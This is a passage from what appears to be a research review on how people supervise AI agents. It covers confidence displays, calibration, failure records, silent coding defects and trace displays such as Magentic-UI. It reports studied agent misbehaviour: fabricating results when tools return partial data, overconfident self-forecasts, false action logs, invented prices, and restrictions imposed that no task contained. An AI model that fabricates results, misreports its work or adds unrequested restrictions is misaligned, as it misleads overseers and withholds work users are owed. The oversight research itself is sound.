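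People also infer a model's confidence from text that contains no such phrases. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' judgements with the models' *internal confidence*, calculated from the probabilities a model gives to possible next words. In the first experiment, 122 people read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

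For all three models in the study, internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, and they were generally too confident in the answers to multiple-choice questions. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey. In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

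Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, for example where "I am not sure" came with low confidence. Readers judged these answers considerably more accurately. But as in the income experiment, knowing better when to doubt the AI didn't improve people's own answers. This was because most readers in this study lacked the knowledge to correct the model on the multiple-choice questions. When they did choose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

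### One figure or many

An agent's display could show one uncertainty figure for the whole task or one for each step. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared similar ways of showing uncertainty in single answers. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from a language model, four right and four wrong. Some people saw no information about uncertainty, while others saw a bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a figure for each argument, or red shading on individual words.

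Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays didn't increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw a figure for each argument also did less checking of their own, such as searching the web or opening links. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

The display with figures for each argument is the most similar to a trace with a percentage next to every step. People seem to have relied on those figures instead of checking, though the figures were meant to show them what to check. The displays also differed in how they calculated and drew the uncertainty, so the experiment can't show that the level of detail alone caused the different results. Still, designers shouldn't assume that more figures will make supervisors more careful. For the refund agent, it might be better to show only the 55% and a button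 for asking the customer.

### When the displayed figure is wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice a misleading confidence score. Their 126 participants guessed which of three cities a photograph showed, saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average stated confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

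Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and only 12 of the 42 with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right, and the three groups trusted the AI to a similar degree.

The confidence scores still affected people's decisions. On the researchers' measure of following wrong advice, people scored 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the well-calibrated one. Underconfidence led people to reject more right advice. The AI's help raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its confidence was well calibrated, 7.2 points when it was overconfident and 6.5 points when it was underconfident.

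In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was over- or underconfident and let them see during practice which answers were right. About three-quarters now recognised the problem. People with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often, but they also lost trust in its predictions and rejected right advice more often. Overall, the extra information did not significantly improve participants' results.

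A warning that an agent "tends to be overconfident" may therefore not help much, since the supervisor has to work out how much to subtract from each figure. Engineers would probably do better to correct the figures before displaying them.

### Agents' forecasts of their own success

The gap in that experiment was only 10 points, but agents can be much further off. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models 100 difficult programming tasks and had another copy of each model estimate the chance of success. The forecaster could read the project's files but not run the code. It made one forecast from the task description alone, others during the work, and one after reading the finished change. In a further version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before answering.

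The table gives the average forecast, with the AUC in parentheses. Some averages come from adding the reported gap to the actual success rate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
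| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

All three models were far too confident, both before and after doing the work. Under the threshold rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, an agent that forecasts a 99% chance of success on average would almost never call a human.

GPT's confidence fell during the work on 71% of the tasks, and Claude's fell on 97%. But confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so a supervisor who stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would have stopped good runs almost as readily as bad ones.

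Forecasts made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished change, although the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the forecaster. In one task involving a browser's dark mode, the forecaster first gave a 45% chance of success because it was unsure of the exact name of a setting. It gave 82% after reading the finished change, which failed.

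Looking for bugs helped somewhat. In another task, an ordinary review gave a one-line change an 85% chance of working. The review that looked for bugs followed the data further, found that the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the change a 25% chance. That change also failed. If a team had accepted every change with a forecast of at least 70%, it would have accepted 72% of the failed changes after ordinary reviews and 45% after searches for bugs. Searching for bugs cost $0.52 per task, about twice as much as an ordinary review.

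For GPT, the search lowered the forecasts by almost the same amount for good and bad changes. A simple statistical correction of the ordinary forecasts worked much better, with an ECE of 0.01 compared with 0.30. But the correction leaves the AUC at 0.58. Most of the corrected forecasts would presumably be close to 35%, so the supervisor would know how often the agent fails but have little idea which changes to check.

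Asking several models didn't solve the problem either. Before work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

These tasks were hard, and the agents usually failed them. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models answering questions were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. An agent handling routine refunds might therefore be less overconfident, or even ask for help it doesn't need.

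### Other ways to estimate confidence

It is easy to ask a model how confident it is, and the way of asking can change the answer. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked three older models for their confidence in answering exam questions before asking separately for the answers. This significantly reduced overconfidence. Asking early may not do the same for agents, since Gemini's forecasts for the programming tasks were highest before the work began.

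Another method is *repeated sampling*, in which the agent makes the same decision several times and the system counts how often it reaches the same conclusion. If the refund agent picks the March order in 6 of 10 attempts, the display shows 60%. This can reveal indecision but not a consistent mistake, since an agent that always overlooks gift vouchers will give the same wrong answer ten times. It also takes much more computation, because ten attempts at each of 30 steps means 300 decisions instead of 30. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of estimating an agent's uncertainty but left out repeated sampling because it needs several attempts at every step.

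A robot could similarly assess its own competence before a task by simulating the task many times. Suppose someone asks a delivery robot to cross a building site within 20 minutes. It simulates 100 journeys with different amounts of mud and traffic, arrives on time in 83 of them, and gets stuck on the same slope in 14. The supervisor can then choose another route or wait for the ground to dry. But if the simulation treats wet clay as firm ground, the robot will report high confidence and get stuck anyway. The Army's squad robot showed uncertainty about its surroundings and resources, but the soldier had to work out what this meant for the robot's chance of completing the task.

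Engineers can also train a separate estimator on traces of past tasks that succeeded or failed. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang and colleagues predict success from how signals of confidence change throughout a trace. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) instead use the model's internal activity as it chooses each action. With small open models on programming and database tasks, their methods beat alternatives that used only the text and its probabilities. A company that rents a model from another company usually can't see this internal activity.

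Hathidara trained the agent itself to state, at every step, the chance that the whole task would succeed. The reward for each forecast was 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the stated chance and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Honest forecasts earn the most on average under this formula. If the true chance is 60%, saying 60% earns an average of 0.76, while saying 90% earns 0.67.

The training made a small model's forecasts much better at separating successes from failures. But Hathidara also tested how well someone could predict success from the step number and output length alone.

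| AUC on recorded tasks | Before training | After training | Step number and output length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Text games (TextWorld) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

In two of the three settings, this crude prediction was better than the trained agent's. One likely reason is that a stuck agent keeps going, so a long run already suggests trouble. The trained confidence still contained some information after Hathidara controlled for step number and run length. In live tests on household chores, training reduced the ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12.

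The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Its confidence may therefore be more useful for deciding which tasks to give it than for deciding when to interrupt it. The programming results fit this, since forecasts made before the work were at least as informative as ordinary reviews afterwards.

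### Finding the step that needs attention

A supervisor who learns that a run will probably fail still has to decide where to step in. To study this, Li, Duan and colleagues took 1,864 runs by two agents and tried four kinds of automated help at every step except the last, including advice from a critic and an action chosen by a stronger model. Each time, they let the agent finish and compared the result with the original run's.

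On tasks in simulated phone and computer apps, the uncertainty signals together identified failing runs with an AUC of up to 0.73. They were much worse at identifying which step to correct, and none ranked the steps reliably. The signals that best detected failing runs were not the best at finding the steps where help made a difference.

Intervening also hurt runs that were going to succeed. Help at a random step lowered their average score by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then trained a monitor to choose where to help and limited how often it could disturb successful runs. The monitor improved results by an average of 7.8 percentage points across all their tests.

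Software provided the help, and a person might correct an agent more skilfully. But a supervisor who checks only the least certain step of a doubtful run could easily miss the mistake. Knowing how this agent usually fails might be a better guide to where to look.

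## Experiments on showing where the agent fails

An agent's uncertainty is a poor guide to which step needs attention, but a supervisor can also use what other people have learned about the agent's mistakes. In experiments, people got better at catching an AI's errors when the errors followed a simple, stable pattern, and struggled when the pattern was irregular or changed. When nothing on the screen indicated a problem, programmers missed most of the defects in a coding agent's work and usually felt confident that the work was right.

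### Signals, records and descriptions

A *live signal* shows that something has gone wrong in the current case. For example, if the refund agent's search of the order history times out, the display can show this before the supervisor approves anything. A *failure record* counts the agent's past mistakes in similar cases, such as refunding the whole sum to the bank card in 12 of 50 orders paid partly by voucher. A *description of weaknesses* states the conditions in which the agent tends to fail, for example "often mishandles orders with more than one payment method".

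A live signal can appear only if the failure leaves a sign that software can detect. A failure record needs past cases whose outcomes somebody has checked, and a short record is imprecise. With 12 errors in 50 orders, the agent's true error rate could plausibly be from about 14% to 37%. A description goes beyond the record, so it can warn about a payment method that the agent has never handled, but it can be too broad. If the agent fails only when a voucher covers most of the price, a warning about all vouchers will make the supervisor check many correct refunds.

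### Learning where an AI goes wrong

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines an AI's *error boundary* as a function that takes a case and the AI's recommendation and returns "true" if the recommendation is right and "false" if it is wrong. A person working with the AI has a rougher version in mind, based on the features they can see. Overreliance happens when that person trusts a wrong recommendation, and underreliance when they distrust a right one.

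To study how people learn this boundary, the researchers needed a task at which nobody could become an expert. They built a game in which objects of different shapes, colours and sizes move along an assembly line, and an assistant called Marvin labels each one as defective or not. The player can accept Marvin's label or press "compute", which always gives the correct label. The true labels were random, so players could learn when Marvin was wrong but not how to recognise defects themselves.

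Accepting a right label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing "compute" earned nothing. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a player who accepts every label earns an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object, the same as a player who always presses "compute". A player who knows where Marvin fails can accept only the right labels and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object. The winnings therefore measure how well the player has learned the error boundary.

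Each version of the game had 25 online workers, and Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This exclusion may make people look better at learning the boundary than they generally are.

Players improved with practice, though not smoothly. One player's Marvin failed on small circles. The player learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to override those too. The player later made another mistake on a small red circle before coming to distrust Marvin on all small circles. Most of this player's mistakes came in the first 45 rounds. A refund supervisor might similarly learn to distrust the agent on gift vouchers but not realise for months that it makes the same mistake with store credit.

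Simple patterns were easier to use. Players earned more when Marvin failed on, say, red squares than when it failed on red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible patterns to consider.

Players had the most trouble when Marvin's errors were irregular. In one version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that matched the pattern and 15% of those that didn't. The share of players who made the best choice stayed close to half and hardly rose with practice. Knowing the pattern was also worth less in this version, because accepting Marvin's label on objects outside the pattern earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when Marvin never failed there.

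As in the vehicle-planning experiments, the agent often made errors, and players saw the result of every choice immediately. Supervisors of an agent that rarely makes errors would probably need far longer to work out even a simple pattern in them on their own.

### When an update moves the errors

The same research group tested what happens when the AI's pattern of errors changes. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), players labelled 150 objects, and after the 75th an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only narrowed the pattern, for example from blue squares to small blue squares. For others, Marvin started to fail on objects they had learned to trust it with.

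Players earned more after the update that narrowed the pattern. After the update that introduced new errors, they earned less than players whose Marvin had not improved, because they had to learn the pattern again.

In the worst case, an update that makes Marvin more accurate could cost a player almost all of the winnings. Before the update, a player who knows the pattern accepts 80 labels out of 100, all of them right, and earns $3.20. Suppose the updated Marvin fails on 15 objects out of 100, all of a kind it used to get right. A player who keeps to the old pattern still accepts 80 labels, but 15 of them are now wrong. The player earns 65 × $0.04 and loses 15 × $0.16, which leaves $0.20.

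Bansal and colleagues measured how well an update preserves what people have learned with a *compatibility score*:

*C* = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

A compatibility score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors. The researchers trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, using two types of model for each of three tasks: predicting reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The new models separated the outcomes better in every case, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. At a score of 0.40, the new model gets wrong 60% of the cases the old model got right. Penalising new errors during training raised the scores, at first with little loss of accuracy.

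These were small models from 2019, and a score for a modern agent could be quite different. But a new underlying model could also outdate the refund agent's record of voucher errors, so the display should at least show which version the record comes from.

### Why one success rate is not enough

Supervisors can learn about some of an AI's weaknesses from its developers. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers use what they learn in testing to write *behaviour descriptions*, which tell users how the AI performs on particular subgroups of cases. Users need this detail because a single success rate doesn't show where the failures are.

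A test of personal assistants shows how much a success rate can leave out. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI systems responsibility for a simulated person's affairs, such as insurance, housing and work, over 60 days. Each of the eight simulated lives contained 24 problems that the agent had to notice and deal with before a deadline, such as an insurer demanding a premium that the bank had already paid. Every system went through each life three times, which made 576 attempts per system.

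Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, solved 208 problems, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max solved 206. But they often solved different ones. Fable alone solved 76, and Qwen alone solved 74. They also failed for different reasons.

| Main problem in failed attempts | Fable | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Did not find, combine or retain the facts | 46.3% | 24.9% |
| Imposed a restriction that the task did not contain | 23.4% | 29.8% |
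| Did not take an available action, or chose or adjusted it badly | 10.1% | 12.9% |
| Lost track of what was done or had changed | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Carried out an action incorrectly | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| Not enough evidence to tell | 15.0% | 18.8% |

A supervisor could use this *failure profile* to decide what to look for. With Fable, they could first check whether the agent has seen all the relevant records. With Qwen, they could also check whether it is following rules that nobody gave it. In one run, a landlord's office rejected a request because the evidence didn't fit the procedure. Qwen guessed that another record was missing, saved a note to retry once it arrived, and was still waiting five days later, although the office hadn't mentioned a missing record in its rejection.

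The right kind of help also depends on the type of failure. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave an older Qwen model a false note that banned it from contacting someone. The model made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 attempts with the note, and in all 60 after the researchers corrected the note. Other failures called for more information. At two of three points where a Gemini agent had gone wrong, it failed in all three continuations without help and succeeded in all three once the researchers supplied the missing facts.

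In the same study, a system's past failures often predicted later ones, which is some reason to trust a failure record. Across all six systems, 64.8% of failures came from problems that the same system failed in all three runs. But a supervisor may learn little about one agent from another's record. The five systems that ran under the same conditions had 425 cases in which a system failed a problem every time, and in 305 of them another system solved the problem at least once.

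The agents repeatedly attempted identical problems, which makes prediction easier than it would be with new refunds. The categories also depend on judgement, because a language model proposed the main cause of each failure and human reviewers checked it. The study shows that the agents' weaknesses differ, but not how much people would gain from knowing them, because no human supervised the agents.

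The game with Marvin suggests that a useful description of the agent's failures should be short, cover most of them, and use features that the supervisor can see. "Fails on orders paid partly by voucher" is useful if the display shows how the customer paid. A warning about an internal property of the payment record might be more accurate but useless to a supervisor who can't see that property when deciding whether to approve.

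### When a warning leads to underreliance

A warning about a weakness raises the supervisor's estimate of *p*, the chance that the output is wrong, but it doesn't establish that a particular output is wrong. In the voucher example, the agent handled 38 of the 50 orders correctly. A supervisor who rejected every voucher refund would stop the 12 wrong ones but also delay refunds to 38 customers who were owed them.

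Bansal and colleagues saw something similar when Marvin failed on 70% of the objects that matched the pattern and never on the others. In this version, fewer than half of the players trusted Marvin even in rounds where it was right. Overriding Marvin on objects that matched the pattern was the better policy, because at these payoffs accepting a label was worthwhile only if it had more than an 80% chance of being right, and the chance for these objects was 30%. This policy rejects some correct labels, which counts as underreliance if each round is judged by its outcome.

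Whether distrust is excessive therefore depends on the consequences of mistakes as well as the error rate. Because the refund warning identifies the agent's usual mistake, the supervisor can check for it before approving or rejecting a refund. It takes a few seconds to see whether the money is going to the card or back to the voucher. If the warning reads only "unreliable on voucher orders", the supervisor doesn't know what to check and is more likely to reject every refund on those orders.

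Acting on past failures can also damage work that is going well. Li and colleagues tested four types of automated help. One used a note on patterns in how earlier runs had failed, and it too lowered the average score of runs that were going to succeed.

### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

The experiments with Marvin used a pattern that players could eventually learn. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested a harder situation, where an agent's work contains a mistake and the supervisor has no specific warning. They recruited people with at least basic Python skills and analysed results from 36 of them. Each participant completed six short tasks with a coding agent, which wrote a function directly into the file.

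The researchers decided in advance what code the agent would produce for each participant's six tasks. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two, it had a *silent defect*, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks. In the other two, it had a *visible failure*, meaning it failed the checks and came with a comment explaining the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their code had to pass the checks before they could submit it.

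One of the silent defects would have mattered to the refund shop. The program was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). After each task, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix (79%). Their confidence was almost as high when they failed as when they succeeded, so asking them whether they were sure would have caught few of these mistakes.

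Most participants did check the code. The researchers traced how far they got with each silent defect:

| What participants did | Tasks (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory automatic checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it after recognising it in this way | 26 |

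Participants fixed another two defects by inspecting and editing the code. The most common failure was to check the agent's work without checking anything relevant to the defect. In 23 tasks, participants made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In another five, the evidence of the defect was on the screen, but they didn't realise what it meant.

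The instructions had warned all participants that the automatic checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that every requirement was met. A provider might put a similar warning in a system's documentation. There was no group without the warning, so the study can't show how much it helped, but it wasn't enough. Participants were told that the checks had gaps, but not what the gaps were. Someone who knows that the agent tends to ignore refunds would know to try an example that includes one.

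Some defects were also much easier to catch than others. Participants fixed 9 of 12 defects in the billing task but only 1 of 12 in a task about class timetables, where the program merged lessons when one began the minute another ended. The 39% therefore depends on the researchers' choice of defects and isn't a general rate at which people catch silent failures.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. These results fit the idea that supervisors need to know the subject well enough to think of the right test, and that frequent use of agents alone doesn't teach them this.

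Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the code, so the difference isn't evidence that supervisors would catch more errors just by waiting longer.

### What a visible failure changes

Dissanayake and colleagues report, without giving a rate, that participants readily identified the visible failures. This isn't surprising, since the screen showed that the checks had failed and why, and participants couldn't move on until the checks passed. The same people, working with the same agent, missed most of the defects that the checks did not expose, which shows how much a supervisor's success can depend on whether failures are signalled.

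Overall, participants were no more careful after a visible failure. They fixed 38.9% of silent defects that came before one and 40% of those that came after. But the timing may have mattered. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after the visible failure, but 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between.

The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.046) and remained so after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and two more fixes would have raised the rate from 9% to 27%. The researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds in larger studies, a supervisor's extra caution after an error could disappear the next time the agent succeeds, which most agents do often.

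Feedback on participants' own results may have had a more lasting effect. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done. They had fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in that first round, and fixed 18 of 35 in the second. They were about equally likely to do extra checks in both rounds, but recognised the defect more often in the second. Their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. One participant said that failing a task they had felt good about made the questions look like traps. Practice could explain some of the improvement, and people who suspect a trap in a laboratory may behave differently at work.

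An organisation could give its supervisors similar feedback by rechecking a sample of approved cases and showing them which ones were wrong. The rechecks would also supply the verified outcomes that a failure record needs.

### When a tool fails and the agent invents the result

Coding defects can cause silent failures, and so can broken tools that the agent depends on. An agent that can't read a file, for example, may tell the supervisor, or it may make up the answer.

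Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested what agents report when their tools fail. They gave four agents 30 tasks that involved files, databases and web requests, and made a tool fail in one of nine ways. They compared the agents' final answers with the correct ones in 2,100 runs. Depending on the model, between 6% and 26% of the runs ended in *fabrication*, where the agent confidently stated a wrong or unsupported result. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent reported "total revenue across all rows" as 32,000, but the true figure was 48,750.

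The type of fault affected the rate of fabrication more than the choice of model did.

| What went wrong with the tool | Right answer | Invented answer | Admitted failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It returned only part of the data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| It returned damaged data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| It refused permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| It timed out | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
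| The database was locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Refusals usually stopped the agent from finishing, but in most cases it didn't claim to have finished. Incomplete data was more dangerous because it looked like a normal result. In a further experiment, Kaynar and colleagues changed only what the tool returned at the same point in the task. Agents invented answers in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data and in 16.0% when they were told plainly that the data was unavailable.

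When a tool kept visibly failing, agents that retried it three or more times invented an answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried once or not at all. When the data was partial or damaged, agents rarely asked for it again and usually built the rest of their work on it.

The refund agent could fail this way without any error appearing in its trace. Suppose the order system normally lists every earlier payment to the customer, but this time returns only the first page, which leaves out the €60 paid for late delivery. The agent reports that there are no earlier refunds and proposes to pay €240. Its reasoning is sound given the list it received, and it may report high confidence.

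Telling agents never to invent data reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but did not reduce it when the data was incomplete, presumably because an agent can't report a gap it hasn't detected. The researchers also added a monitor, in which a stronger model looked for problems and code checked the figures in the answer against what the tools had returned. This reduced fabrication to 10.8% and raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%.

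With incomplete data, however, the monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It was designed to step in after an error, and incomplete data doesn't produce one, so it never acted in 224 of 324 such runs. Checking the figures didn't help much either, because an answer calculated from half a table is consistent with that half.

An early version of the monitor also shows how a live signal can cause underreliance. It only asked a model whether the final answer was invented. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones. A supervisor who saw alarms this unreliable every day would have good reason to start ignoring them.

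Two of the four agents were older Llama models, and stronger agents may invent results less often. But DeepSeek-V4, which had the lowest rate overall, still invented results in 27.2% of the runs with incomplete data. The tool faults were also introduced deliberately, so the figures measure what agents do when a tool fails, not how often tools fail in practice.

When the agent's data is incomplete, the most promising signal would come from outside the agent. If the order system reported that it had returned 10 of 14 entries, the display could show that count next to the agent's claim that there were no earlier refunds. The supervisor would then have a specific reason to open the record and look for the missing four entries.

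## Experiments on checking an agent's plan and record of actions

A supervisor may have to read dozens of steps in an agent's record to find a missing entry. Most of the experiments described so far asked people to judge one recommendation or short answer. A few newer ones gave them a whole trace, which mixes information about the agent's situation, its reasons and any signs of failure. People missed many errors in these traces, often because the agent's process looked sensible. A better-organised display may have saved them some time, but it did not clearly help them catch more errors.

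### What Magentic-UI shows

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a web-browsing agent that Microsoft Research built for studying how people work with agents. Its display is fairly typical of present-day agents:

1. *The plan.* The agent proposes a list of steps in plain language, such as searching for recent papers and then putting them in a spreadsheet. The user can rewrite the steps, and must accept the plan before work begins.
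2. *The actions.* As it works, the agent lists each action and its reasons. When it finishes a step, the list collapses into a summary, which the user can open again.
3. *The browser.* The user can watch the web pages live and take over at any time. An icon next to each action opens a screenshot from that moment.
4. *Requests for approval.* The agent always asks before actions that its developers marked as irreversible, such as uploading a file. It never asks before scrolling. A click might or might not be irreversible, so a second language model decides whether to ask.
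5. *The final answer.* The user receives a text and any files, and can ask follow-up questions.

The list doesn't include a confidence figure or a record of past failures. But the length of a run is a rough indicator of failure, as it was for the agents Hathidara trained. On one set of web tasks, Magentic-UI's median run took 114 seconds when it succeeded and 237 seconds when it failed.

### The aquarium passes

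*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, published in February 2026, reports three studies of how well people check this agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before.

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI to run three tasks at the same time: putting a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, listing all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, planned four visits. Participants could change the plan, step in and try again. Even so, the person and the agent together got 1 of 9 finished pizza orders wrong, along with 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

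The aquarium task only requires adding up the ticket prices for four visits and subtracting the price of the passes. But in six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price, so it estimated one and carried on. The total includes four tickets for each child who needs one, so an estimate $5 too low understates the saving by $20 per child. Only three people noticed the estimate, and none of them reached the right answer.

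The agent also had to decide whether the family lived in Washington State, because residents pay a different price. It left the box for claiming residency on the aquarium's website empty and used the non-resident price. Two participants noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching. At a children's museum that listed all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the family did live in the state. Because it didn't know where the family lived, it seems to have made whichever assumption was easiest on each website.

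The researchers accepted such default choices as correct unless the participant had asked for something else, so the residency assumption did not by itself count as an error. Stricter marking could only have made the results worse.

The estimate and the assumption were easy to miss because the calculation still produced a plausible saving. Like the defects that passed the automatic checks in the coding-agent experiment, they produced no visible error. To catch them, a supervisor would have had to open the right step and ask where the number came from.

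The record of actions can also be wrong. In the one failed pizza order, the participant added two side dishes. The log listed three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. This is a simpler problem than unfaithful reasoning because the supervisor can check the log against the cart.

Participants varied in how much they checked. One read the code and every screenshot, while others looked only at the final result or opened the trace only if the result seemed odd. Three had doubts about the agent's procedure but accepted its work anyway. One of them said, "I'm just gonna trust it," after seeing that the aquarium prices didn't come from the official website.

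Mozannar and colleagues, reporting on the same sessions, found that people disagreed about how easy it was to return to a task after doing something else. Some could catch up from the summaries, but others had trouble working out what the agent had done while they were away, and two suggested a short statement of where each task stood. Several also found the text wordy and the screenshots repetitive.

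The participants were new users with three tasks running at once, and the study did not test a second display for comparison. The 10 wrong calculations therefore show that people can miss such errors with a full trace available, but not how much the trace contributed.

### A flowchart, a cited summary and a checklist

The researchers next tried three shorter ways to present a finished run:

- A *flowchart* shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
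- A *cited summary* explains the answer in a short text. Clicking on an underlined phrase opens the screenshot that supports it.
- A *checklist* shows requirements and assumptions. A *requirement* is something that must be true for the answer to be right, such as a train search covering only Fridays, and it gets a tick if the agent met it. An *assumption* is a choice the agent made that affects the answer, such as that the family buying museum passes doesn't want to bring guests.

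The researchers made all of these by hand from real runs. With each design, participants judged two wrong answers and one right one. Eight of the participants had been in the first study. They could call each answer right or wrong, or say they had too little information to tell. For some tasks, the researchers counted that last response as correct. The full trace was always available.

| Design | Wrong answers spotted | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
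|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Reviewers did best with the checklist, but each design had its own questions, and the checklist's may have been easier. Reviewers also spent longer with the checklist and consulted the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited summary, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra reading.

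Six participants who accepted a wrong answer explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps seemed logical, so they would believe the result. This is risky because sensible steps can still use wrong information. In the aquarium calculation, the agent opened a website, looked for prices, multiplied and subtracted, as a careful person would, but one of the prices was wrong. A flowchart of these steps would look equally sensible whether that price was right or invented.

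Looking at the process did help when a step was missing. One reviewer found an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the people recommending something had children, as the question required. A summary of the process seems to reveal skipped steps better than badly done ones.

Other reviewers accepted wrong answers because the display offered evidence for them, which can make an answer look verified even if nobody checks the evidence. Some didn't open every screenshot behind a claim, or believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

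Reviewers still needed to see some of the agent's process. Some found the checklist disconnected from what the agent had done, and one complained that the cited summary put the steps in a different order, which made an early mistake harder to trace. On average, reviewers liked the checklist best and the ordinary Magentic-UI display least, but they expected the ordinary display to help them most with checking because it had the most detail.

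### A combined display

The third study tested a display that combined the most useful parts. It had the full trace, a short summary with citations, and a checklist whose items linked to the matching text and screenshots. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant its status was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it.

Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with a copy of the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and the tasks, which makes this comparison fairer than the previous one. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

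The table gives Hedges' *g*, the measure that Vaccaro and colleagues used, with its 95% confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the results are compatible with the display having no effect.

| | Ordinary display | Combined display | *g* | 95% interval |
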